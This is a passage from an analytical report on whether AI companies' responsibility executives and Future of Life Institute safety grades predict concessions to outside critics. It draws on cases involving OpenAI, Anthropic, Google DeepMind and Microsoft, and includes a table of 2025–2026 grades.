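These cases show that a company can concede to outsiders' demands without an active responsibility executive. OpenAI made the largest concession of the five while its preparedness post was empty or nearly empty.

These disputes can't show that such executives make no difference. Disputes become famous when a company resists or the press is already involved, and an officer who quietly persuades colleagues to accept a reasonable request leaves no public dispute to study. Also, the most senior people tend to announce decisions, regardless of who argued for them.

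Companies conceded to two of the four demands for restraint, both in cases where they also faced serious legal exposure. OpenAI faced it from the attorneys general, and Microsoft from European privacy law. That fits the view that regulators matter more than officers. But even if legal exposure had no effect, the two concessions would fall on the two exposed companies by chance one time in six. Anthropic's refusal also shows that a company can resist a government with a great deal of power over it.

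OpenAI's vacancy from spring 2025 to February 2026 offers a better way to study this. A researcher could collect every request outside critics made to the company before, during and after the vacancy, and check whether the company handled them differently while the post was empty.

### Do better-rated companies concede more?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the source of the grades below. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers scored nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mostly on public information and a survey that five of the companies completed. Microsoft was not among the nine.

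| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Overall, July 2026 | C+ | C | C |
| Overall, previous edition | C+ | C+ | C |

The previous edition came out in December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI, so it isn't neutral, but it leaves the grading to the reviewers. The governance grade is based on only four indicators. Since reviewers mostly see what companies publish, a company can raise its grade by describing its rules more fully, whether or not anyone follows them.

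The governance grades rank three of the companies in roughly the order their published decision rights suggest, with Anthropic first, but they don't match the record of concessions. OpenAI, with a C, made a concession by keeping its nonprofit in control. Anthropic, with a B, refused both the hunger striker and the Pentagon, though many of its critics wanted it to refuse the Pentagon. Google DeepMind, with a C−, made no known concession to the lawmakers or the hunger strikers. Microsoft also made a concession, but it has no grade to compare.

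With only three graded companies, almost any pattern could be due to chance. The grades also came after the 2025 disputes, so a concession could have raised a company's grade. For example, if the reviewers gave OpenAI credit for nonprofit control, its grade partly reflects that concession.

Highly rated companies have also moved away from what some critics want. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military work between 2024 and 2026, naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies involved. Krishan adds that the reviewers singled out Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", even though it had the highest overall score.

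A fairer comparison would look at how companies with different grades respond to the same demand. The hunger strikes come closest to this. Within a few days, protesters pressed the companies with the best and worst governance grades of the three to stop the AI race, and neither company conceded anything.
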